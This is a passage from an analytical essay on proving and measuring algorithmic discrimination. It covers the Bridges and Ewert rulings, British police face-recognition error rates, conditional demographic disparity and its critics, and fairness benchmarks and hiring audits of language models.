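The force also pointed out that two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The court said that people make mistakes too, especially when identifying strangers, and that the force learned nothing about the software from a human check. The court declared that the force had breached the equality duty, as well as privacy and data protection law, but did not order it to stop using the system.

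### Eighteen years of complaints in a Canadian prison

Canada's prison service had a much clearer warning that its assessment tools might be biased. Jeffrey Ewert, who belongs to the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In April 2000 he began to complain that the service was assessing him with tools that nobody had validated for Indigenous people. He eventually challenged five of them, including a psychopathy checklist and Static-99, which estimates the probability of sexual and violent reoffending. The service took results from some of the tools into account when it set his security level and considered him for parole and escorted absences.

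The developers had tested the tools mainly on people who were not Indigenous. Stephen Hart, a psychologist who gave evidence for Ewert, thought the tools were probably less reliable for Indigenous prisoners, but could not say whether the effect was tolerable or profound. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, said they were valid for both Indigenous and non-Indigenous prisoners, but the trial judge found her evidence of little help. A 2013 study supported the psychopathy checklist, though Hart discounted the study partly because its sample was small.

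In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges held that the prison service had breached its governing statute, which requires it to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that information about offenders is as accurate as possible. An appeal court had required proof that the tools gave false results, but Justice Wagner, writing for the majority, held that Ewert only had to show that the service had not taken reasonable steps to avoid relying on such results. The service had known of the concern since 2000. It had checked some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, and it could feasibly have researched the five tools at issue. Wagner also relied on a provision that requires the service to respect cultural differences, which he read as a direction to advance substantive equality. The two dissenters thought that the accuracy duty only required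 the service to record test scores correctly.

All nine judges rejected Ewert's equality claim under section 15 of the Charter. He had shown a risk that the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but not that they overestimated those prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment. A tool might sort Indigenous prisoners into high and low risk less reliably but still estimate their average risk correctly. It overestimates their risk if, for example, a given score predicts that 30 per cent will reoffend but only 20 per cent of Indigenous prisoners with that score do. Wagner noted that the tools could also underestimate risk, which would endanger the public.

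Ewert therefore lost the constitutional claim because he lacked evidence, which the prison service was best placed to produce and had failed to look for. *Fraser*, decided two years later, lets claimants rely on clear statistics alone, but this would not have helped Ewert, who had none. Under *CHEZ*, a refusal to disclose information can count against a defendant, but an organisation that has never looked for bias has no findings to disclose. A separate duty to test for bias requires the organisation to produce the missing evidence.

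### Who must test, when and on whom

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) explain in *Proving algorithmic discrimination* that *Bridges* required the court to decide how to divide the burden of testing between the government and the person affected. Both courts put this burden on the public body that uses the tool, but the duties they impose differ in other ways.

| | *Bridges* | *Ewert* |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | Before use and throughout it, including trials | Whenever the service uses information about an offender; a claimant may need to show a reason for doubt |
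| Whose results matter | Everyone the cameras scan, by race and sex | Indigenous prisoners |
| Evidence required | Reasonable steps to establish that there is no "unacceptable bias", directly or through independent checks | Research into whether, and how far, the tools work differently for Indigenous prisoners |
| If the test finds bias | The authority decides how much weight to give it | The service may have to stop using the tool or change how it uses it |

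*Bridges* is stricter than *Ewert* about timing but less strict about consequences. Neither court said how large a difference is acceptable. The two duties generally don't cover private companies such as banks, but the EU's AI Act also places testing duties on developers.

### How British police tested afterwards

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, published tests of the live face recognition system used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. At a threshold of 0.6 or higher, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by sex or ethnicity. At lower thresholds, Black people were more likely than others to set off false alerts.

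The laboratory found a much larger gap in a different tool, which searches the national police database for a face from a source such as a shop's camera. In results published in December 2025, it measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a match. At a low threshold, this happened for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4.0 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent. *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by the software vendor CaraComp, repeats that last figure when discussing a Metropolitan Police trial of face recognition on phones. The figure can't be taken as the error rate of those phones, because rates depend on the software, the threshold and the size of the database.

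The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a replacement algorithm without significant bias. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that the algorithm used for such searches was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and some acted on a match without making enough enquiries. This supports the Court of Appeal's doubts about relying on a human check.

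Field trials are much less informative about groups. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a 2026 trial at London railway stations and had one false match. Suppose 10,000 of those faces belonged to one minority group and none produced a false match. As a rule of thumb, no errors in n attempts means that the true rate is probably below 3/n, which here is 0.03 per cent. The group's false match rate could therefore still be up to about 150 times the overall rate.

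Testing the software also doesn't show whom the police choose to scan. South Wales officers can now photograph someone with a phone and search for a match. In 2025 they did this to 271 people, of whom 24 per cent were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 7 per cent of the local population and 11 per cent of people arrested (Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), again summarising the Guardian). Relative to population, officers scanned people from ethnic minorities about four times as often as white people. Even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, people from ethnic minorities would still have about four times as many false matches per head.

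### Does the duty produce anything but paperwork?

Critics can object that an authority may satisfy the equality duty by commissioning a test, reading the results and carrying on as before. British police came close to this. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold for database searches after learning of the bias, then returned to the lower, more biased setting a month later because forces complained of getting fewer leads.

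Canadian critics make a similar complaint about *Ewert*. The ruling did not invalidate any decision about Ewert himself. Nelligan Law's *Discrimination in Canada's prisons* reports that the Canadian Association of Elizabeth Fry Societies, which works with imprisoned women, complained that the court had "left it up to CSC [the Correctional Service of Canada] to research its tools" despite the service's record of failing to do so.

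But the research has produced findings the authorities could act on. *What We Know and Don't Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders* found that common tools predict reoffending by Indigenous people, though less accurately than for others. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, written in response to *Ewert*, concluded that the evidence now justified using Static-99R to predict sexual reoffending by Indigenous people, but did not justify using the similar Static-2002R. Leitch, in *The Constitutionality of Classification*, argues that a 12-item scale for setting security levels may work as a whole even though some of its items do not predict anything for Indigenous prisoners.

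Such studies have the same weakness as the mislabelled hiring data in the parcel company example. The Supreme Court of Canada noted that the authorities are more likely to revoke Indigenous offenders' parole and return them to prison. If a study counts every return to prison as reoffending, a tool can score well by predicting how officials treat Indigenous people.

The objection is right if the duty requires only testing, since *Bridges* does not oblige the police to choose the fairer threshold. But it underrates how useful the results are to other people. Published error rates give a person whom the police wrongly stop the evidence that Ewert lacked, and the authority then has to justify the gap between groups under the ordinary law of indirect discrimination. Hill and Wolfe, in *Ewert v. Canada*, point out that the prison system is so opaque that outsiders glimpse these decisions only through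 cases like his. The duty is therefore most useful when the authority has to publish what it finds.

British law may add enforcement. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a statute on face recognition and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

### Conditions for deploying a model

Much of this can become a condition that a public body must meet before it uses a model. Suppose a council wants a language model to summarise housing applications for the staff who decide them. It could adopt these rules:

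1. The council obtains test results for the exact version and settings it will use. The supplier may keep its training data secret but must allow the test.
2. The test uses applications like those the council receives, and reports errors as a share of all applications from each group.
3. The council repeats the test whenever the supplier updates the model or the council changes its instructions. The supplier in *Bridges* released a new version about once a year.
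4. The council may rely on staff to catch errors only if it has measured how many they catch.
5. The council publishes the results, and stops using the model if the gap between groups exceeds a limit set in advance.

The first four follow the reasoning in *Bridges* and *Ewert*, though neither court spelled them out. The fifth goes further than *Bridges*, and the council would have to choose the limit itself. To show that serious errors affect fewer than one in 1,000 applications from a group, it would also need about 3,000 applications from that group with no serious errors. Few councils have that many, so several could share a test. Each would still have to check that the shared applications resemble its own, because a test on applications in fluent English would be weak evidence of how the tool treats residents who apply through an interpreter.

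## Turning the legal test into a statistic: conditional demographic disparity and its critics

A council that caps the gap between groups must also decide how to calculate it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that no formula can determine whether an AI system breaks EU equality law. But they propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard statistic that developers could routinely produce and judges could use as evidence.

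### What judges leave open

"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" reviews European judgments and finds that courts settle, case by case, questions that a programmer would have to answer in advance, such as whom to count. It reports that the CJEU rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule at issue applied to all of Germany. For a job that Amazon advertises online, a court could count everyone the advert might reach, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants.

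Another question is how large a gap must be to count. The CJEU uses phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more". In several cases about part-time work, it was enough that women made up 87 to 89 per cent of those affected. One of the court's advisers thought 60 per cent would probably be too low. A smaller gap can be enough if it persists for years. The Supreme Court of Canada likewise refused to set a fixed threshold in *Fraser*.

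Courts also differ over which people to compare. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), British workers needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal, and 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met the condition. The CJEU said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men and women who could meet it and the proportions who could not. Wachter and colleagues call this the court's "gold standard", but found that the court often looks only at the people who lose out or only at those who benefit.

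Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell regard most of the flexibility in EU non-discrimination law as deliberate and valuable, because judges and regulators, unlike software companies, have a democratic mandate to decide how much inequality is too much. But flexible rules worked partly because people could see discrimination happening, for instance when colleagues kept getting promoted ahead of them. A person whom an algorithm turns down rarely sees how it treated anyone else. Courts will therefore need statistics more often, and companies could choose whichever makes their systems look fairest. Wachter and her colleagues propose standardising the statistical evidence and leaving courts to decide whether it shows unlawful discrimination.

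### The calculation

Let D be a group's share of the people whom a rule disadvantages, and let A be its share of the people who benefit. Demographic disparity exists if D is larger than A.

Wachter and colleagues find that some judgments use a cruder test, which they call negative dominance. Under this test, a group suffers discrimination only if it makes up more than half of those who lose and less than half of those who benefit. The test agrees with demographic disparity when comparing equal numbers of men and women, but not for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees and disadvantages all 10 Black employees. It can escape a finding of negative dominance by also disadvantaging 10 white employees, only a tenth of the white workforce. Wachter and colleagues want courts to use demographic disparity instead.

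To measure the size of the disparity, a tester can subtract A from D. For the conditional version, the tester first sorts people by another attribute, such as the job they applied for, then subtracts A from D within each category and averages the results, weighting each category by its number of applicants.

Suppose a company recruits for engineering and care jobs. It accepts half of the applicants for engineering and a fifth of those for care, whatever their sex.

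| Stream | Men accepted | Women accepted | Women's share of rejections | Women's share of acceptances | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 200 of 400 | 50 of 100 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Care | 20 of 100 | 80 of 400 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Both | 220 of 500 | 130 of 500 | 57% | 37% | 0.20 |

Overall, 44 per cent of men and 26 per cent of women succeed. The disparity for women is 0.20 across the company and zero once the tester conditions on stream.

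The same thing happened in graduate admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, published in 1975. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In the six departments that Wachter and colleagues re-examine, women made up 46 per cent of rejections and 32 per cent of admissions, a disparity of 0.14. After conditioning on department, women made up 40 per cent of rejections and 42 per cent of admissions, a slight advantage.

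That average does not show that one unusual department admitted 82 per cent of its 108 female applicants and 62 per cent of its 825 male ones. Chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 30,000 tries, yet the authors attribute the differences between departments to chance. A tester should therefore report each category's result as well as the average.

### Whether to condition on stream

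Both of the company's figures, 0.20 and zero, are correct. Which one matters depends on facts that are not in the table.

If applicants chose their own stream and the company needs far more engineers than care staff, the company has at least the beginnings of a justification. If a model instead used CVs to assign applicants to streams and sent most women to care, the disparity within each stream would still be zero, but the assignment would be part of what the women are challenging. Conditioning on stream would then repeat the appeal tribunal's mistake in the prison chaplains' case, where it compared only chaplains who had started since 2002.

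Free choice of stream does not settle which comparison to use either. The officers in *Fraser* had chosen to share jobs, and a woman who chose care could still ask why the company offers so few places there. Wachter and colleagues note that the CJEU looks for a single source responsible for the inequality and able to correct it. This supports comparing across both streams if one employer decides how many places each gets, and within each stream if two unconnected companies run them.

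Weerts and colleagues suggest that an employer who bases new recruits' pay on their previous salaries could be discriminating indirectly, because the practice carries the existing pay gap forward. This makes past pay a harder case, since a tester who conditioned on it would find no gap.

Choosing what to condition on is a choice about justification. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) argues that if a court accepts a factor as a justification, the system should show no disparity after conditioning on it. But the employer has to prove the justification, and a tester who reports only the conditional figure assumes it has already done so. It is safer to report the overall figure first, since 0.20 might be enough to shift the burden of proof. The employer can then point to stream as its explanation, and the conditional figure shows that stream accounts for the gap. The court still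 has to decide whether the employer's way of dividing places between the streams is legitimate and necessary.

### Small groups get small numbers

Subtracting A from D has another drawback, which appears when someone attaches a fixed limit to the result. If p is the group's share of applicants, g the difference between everyone else's acceptance rate and the group's own, and s the overall acceptance rate, then

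disparity = p(1 − p) × g / [s(1 − s)]

For the company in the table, this gives 0.25 × 0.18 / 0.2275, or 0.20. Suppose instead that 20 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and an employer rejects all 20 while accepting half of everyone else. The disparity is only 0.04, because p(1 − p) is small. The company would exceed a limit of 0.10, but the employer that rejected every minority applicant would not.

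Wachter and colleagues rejected negative dominance because it gives minorities less protection when they are small. A fixed limit on the difference between a group's share of rejections and its share of acceptances would have the same defect. Their own proposal largely avoids it, because they intend the measure to describe a disparity rather than deliver a pass or fail, and they report the underlying shares. An auditor who needs a limit should set it on acceptance rates or vary it with the size of the group.

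### Measures that preserve existing bias

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* also divides fairness measures by how they treat existing inequality. Wachter and colleagues call a measure bias preserving if a model that reproduced its training labels perfectly would always satisfy it. Equal error rates are an example, since a model that makes no errors has an error rate of zero for every group. Bias-transforming measures do not treat the labels as a neutral starting point, so someone has to decide openly which differences between groups the system may show.

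Suppose the company trains a model on the decisions in the table, and the model reproduces every one. Its error rates are equal for men and women, but 44 per cent of men and 26 per cent of women still succeed.

The paper's main example is the algorithm that set English school-leavers' grades in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It adjusted grades to match each school's past results, which lowered the grades of strong pupils at schools that had done badly before. Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils lost out disproportionately. After a public outcry, officials used teachers' predictions instead. The paper points out that the algorithm had worked as designed, and that switching to teachers' predictions did nothing about the unequal schooling behind the past results.

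They conclude that anyone who uses a bias-preserving measure for decisions about people may have to justify the resulting gap in court, and they recommend bias-transforming measures instead. This advice suits hiring and lending better than medicine, where doctors want a model to reproduce reliable diagnoses. *The Neutrality Fallacy* makes a related argument against treating an uncorrected system as neutral.

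Which of the two classes a measure belongs to also depends on what the tester conditions on. Wachter and colleagues themselves describe equal error rates as a conditional measure that holds the training label constant. If the company conditioned on managers' old ratings instead of stream, and the managers had underrated women, it would preserve their bias, as a test of equal error rates would.

### Levelling down

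Mittelstadt also objects to levelling down, in which a fairness method closes a gap by making results worse for the better-off group without improving them for the other. A Hertie School notice for one of his talks lists levelling down, alongside bias preservation, as a problem with work on fair machine learning.

The company could bring its overall disparity to zero by accepting 90 more women, by moving 45 places from men to women, or by accepting 90 fewer men. The statistic is the same in all three cases, although the third option helps nobody. Any measure of a gap can be satisfied by making the better-off group worse off, as the American target for Meta's adverts could.

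In hiring, a job denied to one person may go to another, but in diagnosis, worse detection for one group often benefits no one. If a model detects 90 of 100 cancers in men and 80 of 100 in women, lowering its detection rate for men to 80% equalizes the rates but misses ten more cancers. A tester therefore needs each group's results before and after a correction, and should reject any correction that closes the gap only by making a group worse off.

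### Why the law is not a decision tree

Weerts and colleagues subtitled their 2023 paper on algorithmic unfairness *Or Why the Law is not a Decision Tree*, for reasons that go beyond the missing threshold. Courts reinterpret existing law as new cases arise, and EU directives set only minimum standards, so a system that is lawful in one member state may be unlawful in another.

Wachter and colleagues would accept all of this, since they too reject automatic verdicts. They disagree with Weerts and colleagues about how much a common statistic can contribute. Demographic disparity bears mainly on disadvantage, which is only one of the elements that Weerts and colleagues list in a discrimination case. It can also miss direct discrimination. If one manager rejects a qualified woman for being a woman and another rejects a qualified man for being a man, both decisions are direct discrimination, but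 they could cancel out in the company's figures.

This limits what a developer can conclude from a good result, but it is a weak reason not to calculate the statistic. In *Ewert*, the prisoner lost his constitutional claim because the evidence for it did not exist.

### Formalising British law

Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, think that comparing outcomes overlooks a distinction courts care about. Groups may really differ in the thing a model predicts, or the model may be wrong about one of them. They hold the modeller responsible for the second. They define a person's estimation error as

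error = estimated probability − true probability

and their measure, conditional estimation parity, requires the average error to be the same for every group among people with the same legitimate features.

Suppose two groups of borrowers have the same incomes, debts and jobs, and 10 per cent of each group would default. If a bank's model estimates 10 per cent for one group and 14 per cent for the other, the model fails the test. If 14 per cent of the second group really would default, the model passes, even though the bank will refuse more borrowers from that group. Sargeant and Magnusson warn that forcing equal outcomes where true risks differ could harm the group the correction was supposed to help.

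They consider a feature legitimate if it would belong in a true model of the outcome. Hair length may reveal a borrower's sex but has no bearing on repayment. A postcode is legitimate for insuring a house against floods, because it stands in for the terrain, but not for judging a university applicant's merit.

They apply this to a 2018 decision of Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. A bank had refused a man credit for online purchases. Its scoring system awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people of his sex, age, first language and place of residence. The bank did not ask about his income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman. The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but said the bank had to assess the applicant's own finances. It prohibited the practice and threatened a fine.

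The tribunal did not need a disparity figure to see that the bank was awarding points for being female. The case therefore supports Sargeant and Magnusson's argument that a model's inputs should be examined as well as its results. It also supports their view that direct discrimination by algorithms is a serious risk, whereas Wachter and colleagues expected it to be rare.

Conditional estimation parity is harder to use in an audit than demographic disparity, though, because nobody can observe a borrower's true probability of default, and a bank learns about repayment only from people it lends to. A perfectly accurate model would also satisfy the measure, however unequal the society it described, so the measure is bias preserving by Wachter and colleagues' reasoning. Sargeant and Magnusson partly guard against this by telling developers to check the finished model for remaining gaps and, if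 necessary, not to use it.

What counts as the true model also depends partly on law. Sex may well help to predict default, but according to Sargeant and Magnusson, the tribunal treated it as outside the true model because EU law bans its use in pricing financial services.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) is another attempt, designed with EU indirect discrimination law in mind. It compares similar individuals from different groups. This assumes that people can agree on who counts as similar, which is another form of the dispute over stream.

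### A test on a real hiring system

In Barcelona, splitting the figures had the opposite effect to that in the worked example. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the city's employment agency, whose staff search a commercial platform called TalentClue and draw up shortlists for employers. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022. Women were 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates were less even when split by type of job.

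| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pays €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pays over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

An audit of hiring totals alone would have missed all of this. But the table covers shortlisting, an earlier stage than hiring, so some of the difference between the table and the totals may come from the change of stage rather than from splitting the data.

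Galdón-Clavell used ratios of selection rates rather than conditional demographic disparity, and this choice affects how serious the result looks. If equal numbers of men and women were candidates for the middle band of jobs, the demographic disparity in that band would be about 0.07, even though the ratio of selection rates is below the American four-fifths threshold.

The agency's data did not include candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so the audit could not compare equally qualified men and women, the first comparison an employer would ask for. About a quarter of the records did not give the candidate's gender. The agency also had no access to TalentClue's matching rules and kept no record of its staff's search terms, so nobody could tell whether the platform, the staff or the pool of candidates had produced the gaps.

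The measured disparity also depends on the year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate roughly halved. An auditor who pooled all five years would overstate the 2022 gap, while one who looked only at 2022 would leave out most of the people the gap had affected.

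## Language models: when they treat groups alike, when they differentiate, and what developers ask of them

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era received pictures of racially diverse soldiers. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The tuning made sense for a request such as "a doctor", where always drawing a white man repeats a stereotype.

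In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) cite the episode as a symptom of a wider problem: researchers on fair AI often treat any differentiation between groups as unfair. They built a test of whether a language model can tell when it should differentiate between groups.

### Tests that a group-blind model would pass

Wang and colleagues first reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models. A model that ignored protected grounds altogether would do well on 32 of them. Only three of the 37 both made clear what the right answer depended on and required the model to recognise a difference between groups.

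They also sorted the benchmarks by what makes an answer right. The right answer depends on a fact in a descriptive test, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation, and on a value in a normative test, which the tester should state openly. DiscrimEval, for example, checks whether a model makes the same decision about a loan or a job for people who differ only in age, sex and race. It applies the same standard to decisions about going on a date, where few people would accept it.

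Correlation tests record associations, for instance by having a model complete the sentence "The woman worked as". They don't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. More than half of the benchmarks were correlation tests, but Wang and colleagues left such tests out of their own. A model that links women with shopping may be stereotyping, but it also needs that association to recognise the stereotype.

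### Eight sets of questions

Their test has four descriptive and four normative sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Set | What the model has to judge | Basis for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Which of two countries has the larger share of, say, Christians | Population figures |
| Occupation | Which group is over-represented in a job | US labour statistics |
| Law | When American law lets or makes people treat groups differently | 66 legal situations, collected by hand |
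| Asylum | Which religious group has the better claim to asylum from a given country | Data on state persecution |
| Assumptions | Which of two assumptions about people does more harm | The value that assumptions matching a stereotype are worse |
| Statements | Which of two phrases does more harm | The same value, applied to marginalised groups |
| Affirmative action | Which group, if any, needs a greater effort to increase its share of a job | Labour statistics, and the value that past discrimination needs correcting |
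| Cultural appropriation | Who should avoid, or has the better claim to, a cultural activity | The value that exploiting another group's culture is harmful |

Each set has 2,000 questions, for 16,000 in all. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. One question is about a costume contest, and the right answer is that a white American should avoid wearing a Lakota war bonnet. In the matching question, the costume is a tiara, which anyone may wear.

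Wang and colleagues calculate two scores. Suppose a model picks the right group 600 times, picks the wrong group 100 times and answers that there is no difference 300 times in the 1,000 questions where the groups differ. It also picks a group 200 times in the 1,000 questions where they do not.

difference awareness = 600 / 1,000 = 0.60

contextual awareness = 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75

Difference awareness measures how often a model differentiates between groups when the difference matters, and contextual awareness falls if the model also differentiates when the difference is irrelevant. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero on difference awareness. A model that favours the disadvantaged group in every affirmative action question scores 1 on difference awareness but 0.5 on contextual awareness. Guessing gives about a third on both. The formula for contextual awareness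 gives slightly high scores because it leaves out the 100 questions where the model picked the wrong group. Counting them would lower the score to 0.67.

### Why telling a model to be unbiased made it worse

Between September and December 2024, Wang and colleagues ran the test on ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude families. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o had the best fairness scores on two popular benchmarks, all at least 0.95, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Models that did better on a general knowledge exam had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness. All ten models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a model can score almost perfectly on the older benchmarks and still do poorly on the new measures.

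The researchers then tested three of the larger models with four debiasing prompts from earlier work. One prompt tells the model to make sure its answer "is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". Another states that the law forbids taking any protected characteristic into account, and rules out both negative and positive discrimination. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most of all on the normative sets. Some models even stopped giving correct facts. After the prompt, for example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

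These prompts were written to stop prejudice in decisions about people, but a model can also follow them by treating groups as if they did not differ at all. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues asked Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China, without relying on stereotypes, and its first suggestion was Benedict Cumberbatch. The exception was the asylum questions, where the prompts may have made models more likely to grant one group's claim instead of denying both.

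Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, because models then also distinguished between groups where they should not. Wang and colleagues doubt that any single prompt can specify when differentiation is appropriate. They also warn that multiple-choice results may not predict what a model does in real use. Their scores pool questions about race, sex and religion, so a model could do well on one and poorly on another without the scores showing it.

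### Would a court mark the answers the same way?

The affirmative action questions come closest to a legal test. A group qualifies for a greater effort if the job pays more than 1.25 times the median American wage and the group's share of workers in that job is below three-quarters of its share of all workers. If women held 47 per cent of all jobs, their cut-off would be about 35 per cent, which happens to be the limit that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted for Eindhoven's hiring programme.

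But under-representation is only the first thing courts consider, and the questions do not specify what the "greater effort" would be. European judges would probably accept wider advertising, but *Kalanke* and *Abrahamsson* would usually rule out reserving posts. *Van Heerden* also requires that a measure be likely to work and not unduly harm others. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise who is under-represented, but not that it can recognise a lawful remedy.

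The set also has a design flaw, because the jobs in which a group needs more effort are all well paid, while those in which neither group needs it all pay less than 0.85 times the median. A model could get every answer right by favouring the minority in well-paid jobs and nobody in badly paid ones, without using any information about representation.

The questions about harmful assumptions and statements fit Fredman's second aim, countering stigma and stereotyping. They also resemble the *Harksen* test, in which the claimant's position in society affects how serious the discrimination is. However, both legal approaches assess how a rule or practice affects people, rather than which of two insults is worse.

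The questions on cultural appropriation are furthest from the case law. In one, a conference is hiring a speaker to discuss their personal experience of the religious aspects of yoga, and two applicants have similar experience. The expected answer is to choose the Hindu over the Christian. Under EU employment law, choosing by religion would be direct discrimination unless an exception applied, such as a genuine occupational requirement.

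One of the questions that best matches substantive equality law is in the descriptive set on American law. A clothing shop bans headwear, and the model has to say what the shop may forbid an interviewee to wear. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, which applies the idea in *Thlimmenos* that a rule must allow for relevant differences.

### Fourteen models read the same CVs

For decisions about individual people, the best evidence comes from paired tests of hiring. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For about 6,000 American adverts for entry-level jobs, they wrote pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and sex, one with a name typical of Black Americans and the other with a name typical of white Americans. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on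 whether to offer a telephone interview. They compared 24,024 pairs per model by race and, for thirteen of the models, 48,048 by sex.

| Model | Gap by race, in percentage points | Gap by sex, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
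| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one to favour white or male candidates. Its gap by race was a little larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment had found among large American employers. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black and female candidates. The largest gap by race was 3.01 points, in Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues think that developers' later training to align the models with human values first overcorrected the old bias and then brought the models closer to neutrality. This explanation fits the results for the OpenAI models, but the researchers did not test it.

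The averages understate how often a name mattered. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two candidates in a pair got different answers in 3,643 cases, about 15 per cent of the total. A calculation puts the Black-named candidate ahead in roughly 2,180 of those and the white-named candidate in 1,460. Among the models released from 2024 on, even the most consistent gave different answers in 547 pairs. Some of these differences may come from one particular name rather than ethnic origin. Even so, a candidate who loses an interview because of his name is still harmed if another candidate has the opposite experience.

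How much a gap matters also depends on how many candidates succeed. In an American field experiment from 2004, the callback rates were about 6.5 and 9.7 per cent, a gap of 3.2 points and a ratio of 0.67. If a model invites 60 per cent of one group and 63 per cent of another, the gap is nearly the same size but the ratio is 0.95.

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, found a less uniform pattern. They had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower ones. An audit that reported only separate averages for race and sex could miss this, as it could in the South African example of a hiring model that rejected Black women.

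Dialect, like a name, can signal race to a model. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. A model that passes a test that varies only applicants' names could therefore still fail one that varies the dialect of their cover letters.

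### Adding a real employer and a warning against bias

Gao and colleagues write that bias depends on how a model is prompted, but they used one fixed prompt, so their results cannot show this. The prompt included only the employer's name, the job title, the place and the date, which is less than a real recruiter would supply.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) varied the context in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. In a bare setting, a short instruction not to discriminate could remove the gaps between groups. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 per cent in interview rates appeared despite the instruction not to discriminate. The gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Models could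 also infer race from details such as the college a candidate had attended, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

The researchers then located the patterns that represent race and sex inside open models and neutralised them, which usually brought the gaps below 1 per cent. An experiment much like this one would help to settle whether a model discriminates directly.

The choice of test also affects how much bias is found. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a question about how qualified a candidate is, which can reveal differences that a "yes" or "no" hides. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) concludes that the audit method affects results about as much as demographic bias does. A deployer should therefore test a model with the adverts, instructions and type of answer it will actually use, because a reassuring result from a bare prompt is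 weak evidence of how the model will behave at a particular company.

### Could the preference count as a remedy?

A language model's preference for women or minority candidates would be hard to defend as remedial differentiation. In South Africa and Canada, a preference that the model picked up in training without the employer's knowledge would not qualify, because nobody designed it as a remedy. If a developer had trained the preference deliberately, the developer would have had a purpose, but the preference would still not be the employer's plan.

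Another possible defence is that EU law lets an employer prefer an equally qualified woman where women are under-represented, and the two candidates in a paired test have identical qualifications. But the models in these audits assessed one candidate at a time rather than using sex to break ties, so a woman could get an interview that an equally qualified man was refused even when there was room for both. They also had no figures on who already worked at the company, and no way to consider a particular man's circumstances as *Marschall* requires. A tester could sort the adverts by occupation to see whether a model favours women as much for nursing as for engineering, which would show that it is not correcting under-representation.

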